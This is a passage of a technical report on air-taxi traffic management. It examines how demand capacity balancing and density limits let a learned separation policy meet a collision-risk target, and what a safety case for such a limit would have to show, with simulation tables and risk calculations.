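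Errors in flying time of up to 5% seemed to add little delay, but results varied too much between runs to distinguish average delay with these errors from average delay without them. The simulation also had no tactical policy, so it counted overloaded windows but did not show whether aircraft came too close to each other.

The same errors would make more flights miss their windows if the windows were shorter. If arrival errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, about 7% of flights would miss a 12-minute window and about 24% would miss a 200-second window. If DCB fills every 200-second window with seven flights at random times, and their errors are independent, about 37% of windows would receive more than seven flights and about 2% would receive more than ten. Training the air taxi policy at a capacity of 10 therefore gives useful protection against this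 kind of error. It would give less if one slow aircraft held up several others and they all arrived together.

Wind can cause errors of similar size. A 5-metre-per-second headwind lengthens a 9-kilometre flight at full speed from 250 to 290 seconds. A scheduler can allow for forecast wind, but not for errors in the forecast. The same wind may also speed up traffic on another route to the same crossing.

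Sun, Deng and colleagues (2023) note in *Fair and Risk-averse Urban Air Mobility Resource Allocation Under Uncertainties* that weather can change the capacity itself. If a landing site closes, DCB can stop further departures but cannot help the aircraft already in the air. At seven flights per 200 seconds on the two merging routes, about nine aircraft are in the air at any moment. If they divert, they add uncounted traffic to other bottlenecks.

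Aircraft outside the scheme cause the same problem all the time, because the limit covers only flights that file a plan or ask before leaving. A police helicopter with priority, or a drone whose operator shares no data, uses space at a crossing but isn't counted. The tactical policy might still respond to such an aircraft if it can detect it, but DCB would not have made room for it. Neither the air taxi study nor the NASA study tested this case. A safety case would also need to address how an operator would detect that traffic had exceeded the limit, and what it would do next.

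### Schedules with room for error

Instead of counting flights per window, a traffic limit can set a minimum time between each pair of aircraft at the merge. Pruekprasert, Nakadai and Nishinari (2026), in *ETA Coordination at UAM Corridor Merging Points*, calculate how long this gap must be to keep two aircraft 200 metres apart wherever they share a route. The minimum gap directly controls the spacing between aircraft, which a count per window does not.

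They calculate the gap in two ways. The worst-case method puts the leading aircraft as far behind its expected position as the speed limits allow, and the following aircraft as far ahead. The probabilistic method treats changes in speed as random and covers the likely range of positions. Its gap depends on the standard deviation the planner assumes for the random acceleration, and they tested values of 3 and 6 metres per second squared.

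They then simulated ten minutes of traffic on two routes that merge. To disturb the schedule, they forced aircraft in certain stretches to brake for up to 5 seconds in every 10. The table shows the share of the 30 runs that had a collision, and the last row shows how much traffic got through without forced braking.

| Forced braking in every 10 seconds | Worst-case gaps | Probabilistic gaps, 6 m/s² | Probabilistic gaps, 3 m/s² |
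|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 seconds | 0% | 3% | 27% |
| 4 seconds | 0% | 67% | 97% |
| 5 seconds | 33% | 93% | 100% |
| Aircraft through in 10 minutes | 79 | 87 | 107 |

The shortest gaps let through 35% more aircraft than the worst-case gaps, and in mild conditions they were just as safe. But with the shortest gaps, the share of runs with a collision went from none to nearly all as forced braking rose from 2 to 4 seconds in every 10. Even the worst-case gaps failed once braking pushed aircraft far enough outside the assumed speed limits.

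With no scheduled gaps, every run had a collision, even without forced braking. This is weak evidence about learned policies, because the simulated aircraft followed only a simple rule, braking when they came within 208 metres of the aircraft ahead. A better tactical policy might also have prevented some of the failures in the table.

The worst-case method would allow few flights for the air taxis in the 2024 study, whose policy can slow them from 70 to 10 knots. With that speed range and a shared stretch of 3 kilometres, its formula would require a gap of about 76 seconds between flights to guarantee 500 metres of separation, or fewer than three flights per 200 seconds. A schedule can guarantee separation for less traffic when the policy has more freedom to change speed.

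Hemmati, Ayalew and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Free Flight Scheduling Using Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, leave almost no room for such changes. They assume that each aircraft flies straight at constant speed, and they rule out departure times that would bring it too close to any flight already in the schedule. The aircraft then gets the earliest remaining time. In a small-scale simulation, average delay rose from 17 seconds with four aircraft to 33 seconds with seven, for flights that lasted only 15 to 30 seconds. The schedule has no conflicts if every flight goes as planned, but it lets aircraft pass at exactly the minimum separation, so a slowdown at the wrong moment could cause a breach.

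Chen and colleagues suggest treating arrival times as uncertain and basing that uncertainty on how the tactical method behaves. The probabilistic gaps are a step in this direction, but they are based on random acceleration rather than the delays a learned policy causes. Those delays could be harder to model because they depend on how much traffic the schedule lets through.

### Changing the plan after take-off

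A scheduler can also keep updating the schedule during the flight. When an aircraft enters its corridor late, Pruekprasert and colleagues' method recalculates its arrival time and can pass the delay on to the aircraft behind. They leave updates further along the corridor to future work. A later version of NASA's sequential method assigns delays in the air as well as on the ground.

Mohapatra, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Priority-aware UAS Arrival Planning Framework for Multi-layer UTM*, divide the airspace around a drone landing pad into rings at different heights. Each ring has fixed waiting places that hold one drone each. A planner assigns every drone a series of places, a path between them and a landing time. It revises these plans when wind changes the flying times, new drones arrive or a drone needs to land urgently. In simulation, it produced conflict-free plans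 fast enough for operational use.

This handles some errors that ground delay cannot correct, but it needs aircraft that can hover, and the air taxis in the 2024 study cannot stop. Waiting in the air also uses energy and airspace. The planner controls only the area around the pad, so a crowded crossing farther out would need its own controls.

NASA has also used simulated drone traffic around Dallas and Fort Worth to demonstrate a DCB monitor that adjusts flight plans in real time. Such a monitor could replace predicted arrivals with current ones in the count. It would still have to slow or reroute aircraft to reduce an overload already in the air, and those instructions could conflict with the tactical policy's advisories.

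### Several schedulers, one limit

Operators that share a bottleneck need a shared count of flights, because if two companies each scheduled seven flights into the same window without exchanging data, 14 would arrive. In the X4 simulation, NASA and seven industry partners worked on an architecture that included DCB and a service for synchronizing data between their systems. Its successor, X5, tested DCB together with a separate function for sequencing flights, and also tested data exchange between operators (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025).

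Service providers that share data can still differ in how efficiently they use airspace. Ramos González, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact assessment of the Strategic Planning performance in Shared U-space volumes*, simulated three providers that approve drone deliveries near Barcelona. The first reserves a small space around each drone's expected position as it moves, the second reserves whole segments of the route, and the third reserves one large block of airspace for the entire flight. When each had the airspace to itself, they approved 75%, 39% and 37% of requests, respectively. When all three shared it, the first provider's approval rate fell to 58%, because the others had reserved space that their drones mostly did not use.

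Allowing for late departures also reduces capacity. Each approved drone gets an interval in which it may take off, and the airspace along its route stays reserved for the whole interval. Halving this interval roughly doubled the share of flights that the system could approve. A scheme that makes no allowance for lateness can approve more flights, but it works only if all of them leave on time.

Better scheduling can recover some of that capacity. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based multi-agent negotiation framework for conflict-free U-Space scenarios*, Liu, Ramos Gonzalez and colleagues report that processing requests in batches instead of in order of arrival raised the approval rate from 41.5% to 49.8%. They add an auction in which learned bidding programs compete for new departure times for the rejected flights. The auction helps most when a flight's departure time can shift a lot, such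 as a crop survey that can take off up to 50 minutes early or late, but air taxi passengers are unlikely to be that flexible.

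## What did preconditioning achieve in simulation?

When demand capacity balancing (DCB) limited each bottleneck to seven flights per 200 seconds, Chen and colleagues' air taxi policy met their safety target at all three levels of demand they tested. Without that limit, its estimated collision rate was 19 to 208 times the target. The safe limit was lower than the limit in the training traffic, and in the heaviest traffic, flights waited an average of 158 seconds on the ground. These results come from one policy on one small network. Chen and colleagues published their code, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. Several related studies are relevant, however.

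### Finding the highest safe capacity

To estimate the safe capacity on their three-route network, Chen and colleagues set demand at its highest level, an average of 30 seconds between departures on each route, and raised the capacity step by step from 1 to 11 flights per 200-second window. At each step they ran 30 simulations of 30 flights and estimated collisions from the number of NMACs. The safe capacity was the highest that kept this estimate below the target level of safety. They set the target at 0.94 collisions per 100,000 flight hours, a US Department of Transportation figure for general aviation (mostly small private aircraft).

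The approach goes back to a 2022 study by Chen, Wei, Evans and Egorov, *Estimating Airspace Resource Capacity for Advanced Air Mobility Operations*, which used DCB at a single bottleneck and a rule-based tactical method. In that study, departure delays alone could keep aircraft apart, but they significantly reduced efficiency. The 2024 study extends DCB to several bottlenecks, adds the learned policy and keeps the rule-based method as a benchmark.

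The rules set an aircraft's speed by comparing its distance from the one ahead with three fixed thresholds. The following aircraft drops to minimum speed within 150 metres, slows down below a second, larger threshold, and speeds up above a third or when no aircraft is ahead. Like the learned policy, the rules respond only to aircraft within 1,500 metres.

The first three columns of results give estimated collisions per 100,000 flight hours. The last two give risk ratios, which are each method's estimate divided by the estimate with no tactical method at the same capacity. A ratio above 1 means the method increases collision risk.

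| Capacity | No tactical method | Rules | Learned policy | Risk ratio, rules | Risk ratio, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 41.55 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 3 | 56.89 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 4 | 75.51 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 84.32 | 10.30 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 61.52 | 43.06 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 122.14 | 115.34 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.005 |
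| 8 | 112.65 | 242.24 | 3.70 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 145.36 | 370.52 | 23.88 | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 163.31 | 623.08 | 23.49 | 3.8 | 0.14 |
| 11 | 155.52 | 673.24 | 32.39 | 4.3 | 0.21 |

The learned policy meets the target up to a capacity of 7, and the rules meet it up to 4. With no tactical method, only a capacity of 1 is safe, because DCB may schedule two flights in the same window to arrive in the same second.

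Above a capacity of 7, the learned policy gets worse much faster than the traffic gets more dangerous. From 7 to 11, estimated collisions rise by about a quarter with no tactical method, but 49-fold with the policy. The share of collisions the policy prevents falls from more than 99% to about 79%.

### How much could be chance

Some results go against the trend. The rules do slightly better than the learned policy at a capacity of 4, and the policy's estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.66 as capacity rises from 5 to 7. Chen and colleagues attribute both to random variation between simulation runs and note that all these values are within the target.

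The number of events supports this explanation. Thirty runs of 30 flights come to only about 60 flight hours, if the aircraft cruise near full speed. Over that time, the estimates at a capacity of 4 correspond to about 17 NMACs for the rules and 21 for the policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

But the same uncertainty applies to the results that met the target. The target corresponds to about 23 NMACs in that many hours, and the policy had about 16 at a capacity of 7. If NMACs were independent, a policy exactly at the target would have 16 or fewer about 8% of the time. Chen and colleagues got similar results at this capacity with medium and low demand. The three tests together had about 45 NMACs against a target of about 69, which would be hard to explain by luck.

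However, the NMACs are probably not independent. With no tactical method, the estimate drops from 84.32 at a capacity of 5 to 61.52 at 6, or from about 1,800 NMACs to 1,300. If the NMACs were independent, chance would typically shift each count by only about 40. The simulator also recorded about five NMACs per flight with neither a tactical method nor DCB, so it evidently counts the same pair repeatedly while the two aircraft stay close. The 16 NMACs at a capacity of 7 may therefore come from only a few encounters, and one more might have put the result above the target.

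NMACs rise too sharply above a capacity of 7 for this to matter much. A capacity of 8 gave about 90 NMACs, and a capacity of 9 gave nearly 600. The safe limit could plausibly be 6 or 7, but it is unlikely to be 9.

### A safe limit below the training density

When Chen and colleagues tested the policy at 10 flights per window, the cap used in its training, its estimated collision rate was 25 times the target. At a cap of 8, it was still four times the target. The policy fails even in traffic no denser than its training traffic, so unfamiliar traffic cannot be the only reason it fails.

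A cap is only an upper limit, and Chen and colleagues do not give the average time between departures in the training timetables. If that time was long, most training windows would have held far fewer than 10 flights, and the heavy test demand, even at a cap of 8, would have been denser than the policy's usual training traffic. But training became harder each time they raised the cap, which suggests that the training traffic often reached it.

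Lack of room is not an obvious cause either, because a single stream at full speed can carry about 14 aircraft per 200 seconds even at 500-metre spacing. Flights bunching where two windows meet could still cause trouble. Two full windows of flights would just fit at a cap of 7 (14 aircraft) but not at a cap of 8 (16 aircraft). This match may be a coincidence, since the collision estimates depend on the 150-metre distance, and nobody has tested the explanation.

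A simpler explanation is that training and testing used different standards. The policy had very few NMACs in training, but the target requires them to be even rarer, and the reward doesn't include that threshold.

An operator therefore cannot assume that a policy is safe at its training density. The operator has to find the safe limit with a separate test, and for this policy that limit was about 30% below the training cap.

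### Heavy, medium and light demand

Chen and colleagues then fixed the capacity at the safe value for each method and compared high, medium and low demand (30, 60 and 120 seconds between departures on each route), again with 30 runs per setting.

| Method | Estimated collisions per 100,000 flight hours: high demand | Medium | Low | Losses of well clear per flight hour: high demand | Medium | Low |
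|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 205.53 | 137.62 | 76.19 | 467.0 | 313.0 | 162.4 |
| Rules | 908.25 | 559.46 | 193.73 | 1,263.3 | 908.5 | 376.7 |
| Learned policy | 195.51 | 17.53 | 30.85 | 792.4 | 232.5 | 127.8 |
| DCB alone, capacity 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rules with DCB, capacity 4 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 25.9 | 34.8 | 30.8 |
| Learned policy with DCB, capacity 7 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 45.6 | 62.8 | 49.6 |

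At high demand, the learned policy without DCB had an estimated collision rate per flight hour only 5% lower than with no tactical method, and it had 70% more losses of well clear. It also kept aircraft in the air longer, so its estimated collisions per flight were about a quarter higher than with no tactical method.

DCB at a capacity of 7 does not achieve much by itself either. In the capacity tests, it reduced estimated collisions per 100,000 flight hours from 205.53 to 122.14, or by 41%. If the separate effects of DCB and the policy simply multiplied, the two together would leave about 116. The simulation gave 0.66, and this difference is the study's strongest evidence for preconditioning. Nearly all the benefit comes from combining the two, because the policy works very well in the traffic that DCB leaves but hardly at all without DCB.

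The benefit is smaller at low demand but still large, with estimated collisions falling from 30.85 to 0.51. This is surprising, because the busier bottleneck receives an average of only five flights per window, below the limit of seven. If arrivals were random, about 13% of windows would exceed the limit. DCB had little to change in this traffic and added only 16 seconds to the average ground delay. DCB may therefore work partly by removing short peaks, which would mean that most of the NMACs at low demand happened during those peaks. Chen and colleagues do not report when the NMACs happened, which would show whether this is right.

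Another odd result is that the policy without DCB did better at medium demand than at low demand. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this result, and their comment on random variation refers only to the capacity tests. A few long encounters in one or two runs could produce the difference. The policy may also have flown differently, since it delayed aircraft by an average of 78 seconds at medium demand and only 26 at low demand. In the Delft experiments, too, policies trained in dense traffic lost some of their advantage in light traffic. But losses of well clear fell as expected, from 232.5 per flight hour at medium demand to 127.8 at low demand.

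DCB also did not keep aircraft 500 metres apart. With the limit of seven, there were about 46 to 63 losses of well clear per flight hour, including repeated counts of the same pair. Chen and colleagues were not trying to minimise these losses. There were fewer when DCB was used with the rules, probably because a capacity of four leaves wider gaps between aircraft.

### Simple rules fail sooner

Without DCB, the rules were worse than doing nothing at every level of demand, with a risk ratio of 4.4 at high demand, 4.1 at medium and 2.5 at low. As with the geometric methods, training cannot be the cause. In the capacity tests, the rules also went from nearly perfect to harmful over a narrow range, with a risk ratio of 0.01 at a capacity of 4 and 2.2 at 8.

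Chen and colleagues blame blockages of aircraft at minimum speed, and the speeds of eight sample aircraft show how these blockages can start. Under the rules, aircraft often switched abruptly between maximum and minimum speed. One kept speeding up and slowing down because its distance from the aircraft ahead was right at a threshold. Under the learned policy, one of the same aircraft held a moderately low speed for a while, avoided dropping to the minimum, and arrived earlier.

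However, the rules are a weak benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other rule-based manoeuvres could prevent the blockages, but they left these out for simplicity. The comparison therefore shows that a learned policy beats one simple set of rules limited to speed changes, not that it allows denser traffic than the best conventional method would.

### The price in delay

The next table gives the average delay per flight in seconds, with ground delay first and air delay second. Some ground delay occurs even without DCB because aircraft leaving the same site must keep a minimum time apart.

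| Method | High demand | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 + 0 | 9 + 0 | 4 + 0 |
| Rules | 29 + 260 | 9 + 191 | 4 + 94 |
| Learned policy | 29 + 71 | 9 + 78 | 4 + 26 |
| DCB alone, capacity 1 | 2,566 + 0 | 2,581 + 0 | 2,444 + 0 |
| Rules with DCB, capacity 4 | 505 + 15 | 406 + 24 | 293 + 19 |
| Learned policy with DCB, capacity 7 | 158 + 31 | 74 + 33 | 20 + 22 |

DCB alone is perfectly safe in these simulations but impractical, because flights of about four minutes wait about 43 minutes on average. Adding the rules reduces the wait at high demand to about eight and a half minutes, and adding the learned policy instead reduces it to just over two and a half. All three approaches meet the safety target. A better tactical method is valuable mainly because it allows a higher capacity.

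DCB also replaces some delay in the air with delay on the ground, which saves energy. At high demand, it cut the learned policy's airborne delay from 71 to 31 seconds and the number of speed changes from 25.9 to 18.1. At low demand, airborne delay fell only slightly, and the number of speed changes rose from 15.5 to 16.5.

At high demand, these delays apply to a burst of about five minutes, after which the queue can clear. If that demand continued, 360 flights an hour would need to pass the crossing, but a capacity of 7 lets through only 126. After one hour, 234 flights would still be waiting, and the last would leave nearly two hours late. At medium demand, the queue would also keep growing, but more slowly. The 158-second delay therefore does not apply to a service that is always this busy. Such a service would have to refuse or reroute some flights.

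Low demand amounts to 90 flights an hour at the crossing. The learned policy with DCB could handle this indefinitely, but the rules with DCB would fall further behind every hour, because a capacity of 4 allows only 72. For regular traffic, this matters more than the difference in average delay.

### Later work on the same idea

The most direct extension is *Advancing Urban Air Mobility*, Chen's 2025 dissertation from the same group, which addresses how speed changes in the air disrupt the schedule. In the dissertation, DCB replans departures repeatedly, using a trained model to estimate when aircraft will arrive. Chen reports fewer conflicts and better efficiency than with a single round of planning. Chen also proposes using a large language model to adjust the tactical policy's rewards to different traffic conditions.

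The closest test by another group uses no learned policy. Badea, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient conflict detection and resolution for high-uncertainty constrained urban airspace operations*, simulated delivery-sized drones above the streets of central Vienna, with 120 flight requests a minute. Like Chen and colleagues, they limited traffic at intersections so that the tactical method would face simpler conflicts. They did this by sending drones along other streets or at other altitudes instead of holding them on the ground.

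Their planner allows one drone per intersection and altitude layer in each window of 5, 10 or 20 seconds. The windows overlap by half, so two drones in the same layer are always due at an intersection at least half a window apart and can't bunch up where one window ends and the next begins. With 20-second windows, the minimum gap is 10 seconds, or 150 metres at their cruising speed, nearly five times the required separation of 32 metres. With 5-second windows, the minimum gap is only about 38 metres.

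Badea and colleagues combined each limit with each of three tactical methods and compared the combinations with a planner that gives every drone an exact arrival time at each waypoint. They simulated more than 7 million flights in total. The 20-second limit produced the fewest predicted conflicts with every tactical method, and the fewest intrusions with the most cautious one, in which a drone stops before an intersection that another drone could reach first. Flights took about 20 seconds, or about 5%, longer than with exact arrival times, and at least 80% of drones still flew the shortest route.

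In some tests, 30% of drones left late, with random delays averaging 10 or 30 seconds. The number of intrusions stayed fairly constant with the traffic limits but rose with the exact timetables, because late drones flew faster to catch up. This supports using a loose limit on flow and leaving the remaining conflicts to the tactical method, at least for drones that can stop. But every test included planning before departure, so the study does not show how much the limits improve on no planning at all.

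Finding routes that met the strictest limit was also slow. For each batch of flights covering 35 minutes, the planner usually needed 6 to 26 minutes. In one of fifteen batches, it had not found any such routes after half an hour.

A different result raises the question of how much preconditioning a tactical method needs. In *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated 10 to 60 air taxis crossing a circular sector 10 nautical miles in radius, all at one altitude. The aircraft followed Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a geometric method like those tested at Delft. They could turn as well as change speed, and tried to stay 0.6 nautical miles apart. No NMACs occurred at any density in about 71,767 crossings. These crossings total thousands of flight hours, compared with about 60 for each setting in the 2024 study,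 which Wei also co-wrote.

Density affected energy use instead. The median aircraft used less than 1.5% extra energy at every density, but the worst case rose from 7% with 10 aircraft to 44% with 60. Zongo and Wei attribute these extremes to long conflicts involving several aircraft. The share of aircraft that began the crossing with a predicted conflict rose from 13% with 10 aircraft to 62% with 60. In slides on the same study, they say that with more than about 40 aircraft, overlapping conflicts compound before the aircraft can resolve them.

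This does not show that air taxis can do without a density limit. The sector has no merge or crossing that every aircraft must pass through, whereas in the air taxi network two aircraft may reach the merge at the same moment, and neither can turn away. The set-up also controls density to some extent, because the 60 aircraft start at least 2.1 nautical miles apart, more than three times the required separation, and no others enter until all of them have left.

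The result suggests that the capacity of 7 may depend heavily on allowing only speed changes, and that a geometric method could be a stronger competitor than Chen and colleagues' rules. In their slides, Zongo and Wei call MVP's performance at high density "validated" and that of deep reinforcement learning "promising". Testing MVP on Chen and colleagues' three routes, first with speed changes alone and then with turns, would show how much of the limit comes from the policy and how much from the restriction to speed changes.

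## What would a safety case for a density limit have to show?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a density limit, it would need to support four claims:

- At every density up to the limit, the policy keeps collisions below the target level of safety (TLS), which is the highest accident rate accepted.
- Traffic stays below the limit.
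- If traffic exceeds the limit, the operator notices in time and has a safe response.
- The other safety layers work as well as the calculation assumes.

Chen and colleagues' limit of seven flights per 200 seconds is a good example for testing these claims because they derived it from a numerical target. They did not present it as a safety case, and most of their evidence concerns the policy's own collision rate.

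A density limit is one part of an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system may be used. For a driverless car, these might be certain roads, speeds and weather. For a separation policy, they would also include the route layout, the aircraft's speed range, the wind and the quality of the position data. Chen and colleagues assume, for instance, that every aircraft has full access to the others' positions and speeds. Density is an unusual condition because, unlike the weather, it is affected by the policy itself, which packs aircraft closer together if it slows them down.

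### What the target covers

The target of 0.94 per 100,000 flight hours was originally a US government ceiling on fatal accidents of all kinds in general aviation. Chen and colleagues apply the whole figure to mid-air collisions, which leaves no allowance for engine failures, bad weather or anything else. *GA Fatal Accident Rate Down* (General Aviation News, 2026) gives a ceiling of 0.91 for fiscal 2026 and an estimated rate of 0.44 by early May. The air taxis' estimated collision rate of 0.66 is therefore higher than the current rate of fatal accidents from all causes in US general aviation.

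Actual collision rates are far lower. The next table uses figures from *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review of how such systems work and how regulators come to accept them.

| | Mid-air collisions per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
| Target in the 2024 study | 0.94 |
| Learned policy at a capacity of 7 (estimate) | 0.66 |
| US general aviation | 0.025 |
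| Jet airliners worldwide | 0.00015 |

The target is about 38 times the collision rate of US general aviation, where many pilots still rely on seeing other aircraft to avoid them. If the three-route network ran at its limit for 12 hours a day, it would carry 126 flights an hour, each lasting about four minutes, or about 38,000 flight hours a year. At the estimated rate of 0.66, it would have a collision about every four years. A regulator might well reject that for a passenger service on three short routes, so the safety case would first have to justify its target.

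### From near collisions to collisions

Chen and colleagues estimate collisions from the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with this formula:

expected collisions = P(MAC | NMAC) × β × number of NMACs

As before, the chance that an NMAC is also a collision, P(MAC | NMAC), is 0.005038, and the ACAS X risk ratio, β, is 0.005.

Solving the formula for the NMAC rate shows that the target of 0.94 allows about 0.37 NMACs per flight hour, or one every 2.7 hours. The result at a capacity of 7 corresponds to about 0.26, or one every 3.8 hours. Both rates are high for a system meant to keep aircraft hundreds of metres apart. The policy meets the target only because the formula assumes that ACAS X prevents 199 of every 200 NMACs.

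ICAO's concept would leave ACAS X out of the calculation. Without it, the estimate at a capacity of 7 rises from 0.66 to about 132 collisions per 100,000 flight hours, about 140 times the target. To meet the target, the policy would have to have no more than about one NMAC every 540 flight hours. It had none at capacities of 1, 2 and 3, but those tests probably lasted only about 60 flight hours each. To show with 95% confidence that a policy meets this stricter requirement, an operator would need about 1,600 flight hours without an NMAC.

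### What counts as one near collision

Chen and colleagues do not state how they count NMACs, but the large number per flight suggests that the simulator counts the same pair of aircraft repeatedly while they stay close. The simulator evidently did not remove an aircraft after its first NMAC in these tests, although it did in training. The diagram of the rule-based method also suggests repeated counting, because it shows the count increasing by one whenever an aircraft is too close to the one ahead.

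The value of P(MAC | NMAC) also suggests repeated counting. If two aircraft pass each other in straight lines and every miss distance up to 150 metres is equally likely, the chance that they pass within 10 metres is 10/150, or 0.067. If snapshots instead show them at random positions within 150 metres of each other, the chance that they are within 10 metres is the ratio of two areas, (10/150)², or 0.0044. The study's value of 0.005038 is close to the snapshot figure and about one-thirteenth of the figure for whole encounters.

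If the simulator did count snapshots, the formula estimates the number of snapshots with aircraft in contact, not the number of collisions. Two air taxis that cross at right angles at full speed are within 10 metres of each other for at most 0.4 seconds. A count taken once a second would miss more than half of these collisions, but could count two slowly merging aircraft many times. A safety case would need to count each encounter once and record how close the aircraft came.

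The safety case would also need a measurement of P(MAC | NMAC) with the policy switched on. Chen and colleagues measured it in traffic with no intervention, but avoidance can change how severe an NMAC is. In stress tests from Li and colleagues' study of collision avoidance in dense airspace, aircraft in an NMAC came within about 122 metres of each other on average with no avoidance, and about 101 metres with the system that tried to avoid every intruder. A policy might instead make NMACs less severe, if most of its NMACs involve aircraft following each other slowly at just under 150 metres.

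### Would the last layer work that well?

The risk ratio of 0.005 comes from simulations in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022). It is the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) when aircraft followed both vertical and speed advisories, 0.000015, divided by the probability with no avoidance, 0.00301. This assumes that the aircraft always responds. If it failed to respond in one encounter in 200, the ratio would double.

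The next table applies other published figures to the result at a capacity of 7. The risk ratios come from the 2022 study and the 2025 review, and the last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Assumption about the last layer | Risk ratio | Collisions per 100,000 flight hours | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X with vertical and speed advisories, always followed | 0.005 | 0.66 | 0.7 |
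| TCAS on both aircraft, always followed | 0.016 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| ICAO's maximum when both aircraft carry a system | 0.04 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| ACAS X with all advisory types, no response 10% of the time | 0.16 | 21 | 22 |
| ICAO's maximum when only one aircraft carries a system | 0.18 | 24 | 25 |
| Speed advisories only, always followed | 0.44 | 58 | 62 |
| No last layer | 1 | 132 | 140 |

Only the most favourable assumption meets the target. It isn't unreasonable for air taxis without a pilot, because software can respond to every advisory. But the result depends on the aircraft being free to climb or descend, since 44% of NMACs remain when they can only change speed. ACAS X discourages descents at low altitude, according to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues. The simulated air taxis fly at 400 feet, so two aircraft in conflict may not be able to separate in the usual way, with one climbing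 and the other descending.

ACAS X may also perform worse in dense traffic. Near a busy merge, an aircraft that climbs to avoid one neighbour may meet another. The 2022 study by Katz and colleagues simulated encounters between two aircraft, drawing its main set from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. Li and colleagues note that few researchers have studied ACAS X at very high densities. They tested a system that avoids all intruders and is built in a similar way to ACAS X, but can only use turns. Its risk ratio was 0.14 at 40 take-offs per square kilometre per hour and 1.08 at 60. With corrections from a neural network trained for dense traffic, the ratio at 60 fell to 0.20. The lowest ratio in any of their tests was 0.09, which is 18 times the 0.005 in the 2024 study. A system that can also use climbs and descents should do better, but nobody has tested the assumption that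 the ratio stays at 0.005 at every density.

A stream of closely spaced aircraft may also set off many unnecessary alerts. The 2025 review reports that this happened with TCAS as traffic grew around airports. In the air taxi study, losses of well clear remained common at a capacity of 7, and each one might trigger an unplanned climb. The learned policy was not trained on such manoeuvres, because all the aircraft in its training flew at one altitude. ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and air taxis, was still in development when the review appeared in October 2025, so there was no finished product to test.

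### Has the simulation flown enough hours?

The study does not give the total flight time of its 30 runs at a capacity of 7. If the aircraft flew at close to full speed, the total would be about 62 hours, with 16 NMACs. But the test that measured P(MAC | NMAC) covered 1,000 flight hours in 200 runs, or 5 hours per run. If the 30 runs were as long, they totaled about 150 flight hours and 39 NMACs.

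The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the collision rate under both assumptions, treating encounters as independent. Because the simulator probably counts some encounters repeatedly, the table also shows what happens if each encounter produces five NMACs, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Flight hours | NMACs per encounter | Separate encounters | 95% interval, collisions per 100,000 flight hours |
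|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1 | 16 | 0.37 to 1.06 |
| 150 | 1 | 39 | 0.47 to 0.90 |
| 62 | 5 | 3 | 0.14 to 1.9 |
| 150 | 5 | 8 | 0.28 to 1.3 |

Three of the four intervals include the target of 0.94, so even if every other assumption in the formula is right, the simulation has probably not shown that the policy meets the target at this capacity. The results at medium and low demand make it more likely that the policy does. But with 62 hours per setting and five NMACs per encounter, the three levels of demand together had 9 encounters, compared with the 14 that the target would allow. A policy exactly at the target would do at least this well about 12% of the time.

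Choosing the highest capacity that met the target also favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues' final comparison gives exactly the same high-demand result for that capacity, so it probably reuses the same runs. A safety case should include new runs at the chosen limit. It also has to cover lighter traffic. At a capacity of 5 the estimate was 0.90, too close to the target for 30 runs to show whether the policy meets it.

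A modest amount of further simulation would answer much of this. If the true rate is 0.66 and each encounter produces five NMACs, about 600 flight hours, or 300 runs, would bring the upper end of the interval below 0.94. A stricter target would need more efficient methods. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues describes importance sampling, which simulates dangerous encounters more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects the estimate for the difference. Another method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways a system can fail. For a density limit, it could search for departure patterns that comply with the limit but still lead to a collision.

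The limit of seven comes from one trained network on one route layout. An operator would need to measure it again for a different layout or after retraining the network, because more runs of the same simulation would not show whether the limit holds there.

### How much margin the limit needs

Because the policy gets much worse above its density limit, even short breaches can push the average rate above the target. At the limit, the estimated rate is 0.66, which is 0.28 below the target. If demand capacity balancing (DCB) failed completely in heavy traffic, the rate would rise to about 196, and the average would exceed the target if this happened in more than about one flight hour in 700. A smaller breach, with traffic at a capacity of 9, could last for about 1.2% of flight hours before the average exceeded the target. The rest of the safety case would have to show that breaches stay within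 these bounds, which depend on all the assumptions behind the estimates.

An operator can reduce the number of breaches by planning fewer flights than the measured limit allows. The next table extends the earlier calculation to lower planned limits, again for arrival errors with a standard deviation of 60 seconds.

| Planned flights per 200 seconds | Windows with more than seven arrivals | Flights per hour |
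|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37% | 126 |
| 6 | 16% | 108 |
| 5 | 4% | 90 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 72 |

With errors of this size, a planned limit of 5 would prevent most breaches but reduce traffic by 29%. The real margin could be somewhat smaller, because the measured limit already accounts for the delays the policy causes by slowing aircraft down. The margin has to cover only errors the tests left out, such as late departures.

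### Noticing a breach and responding

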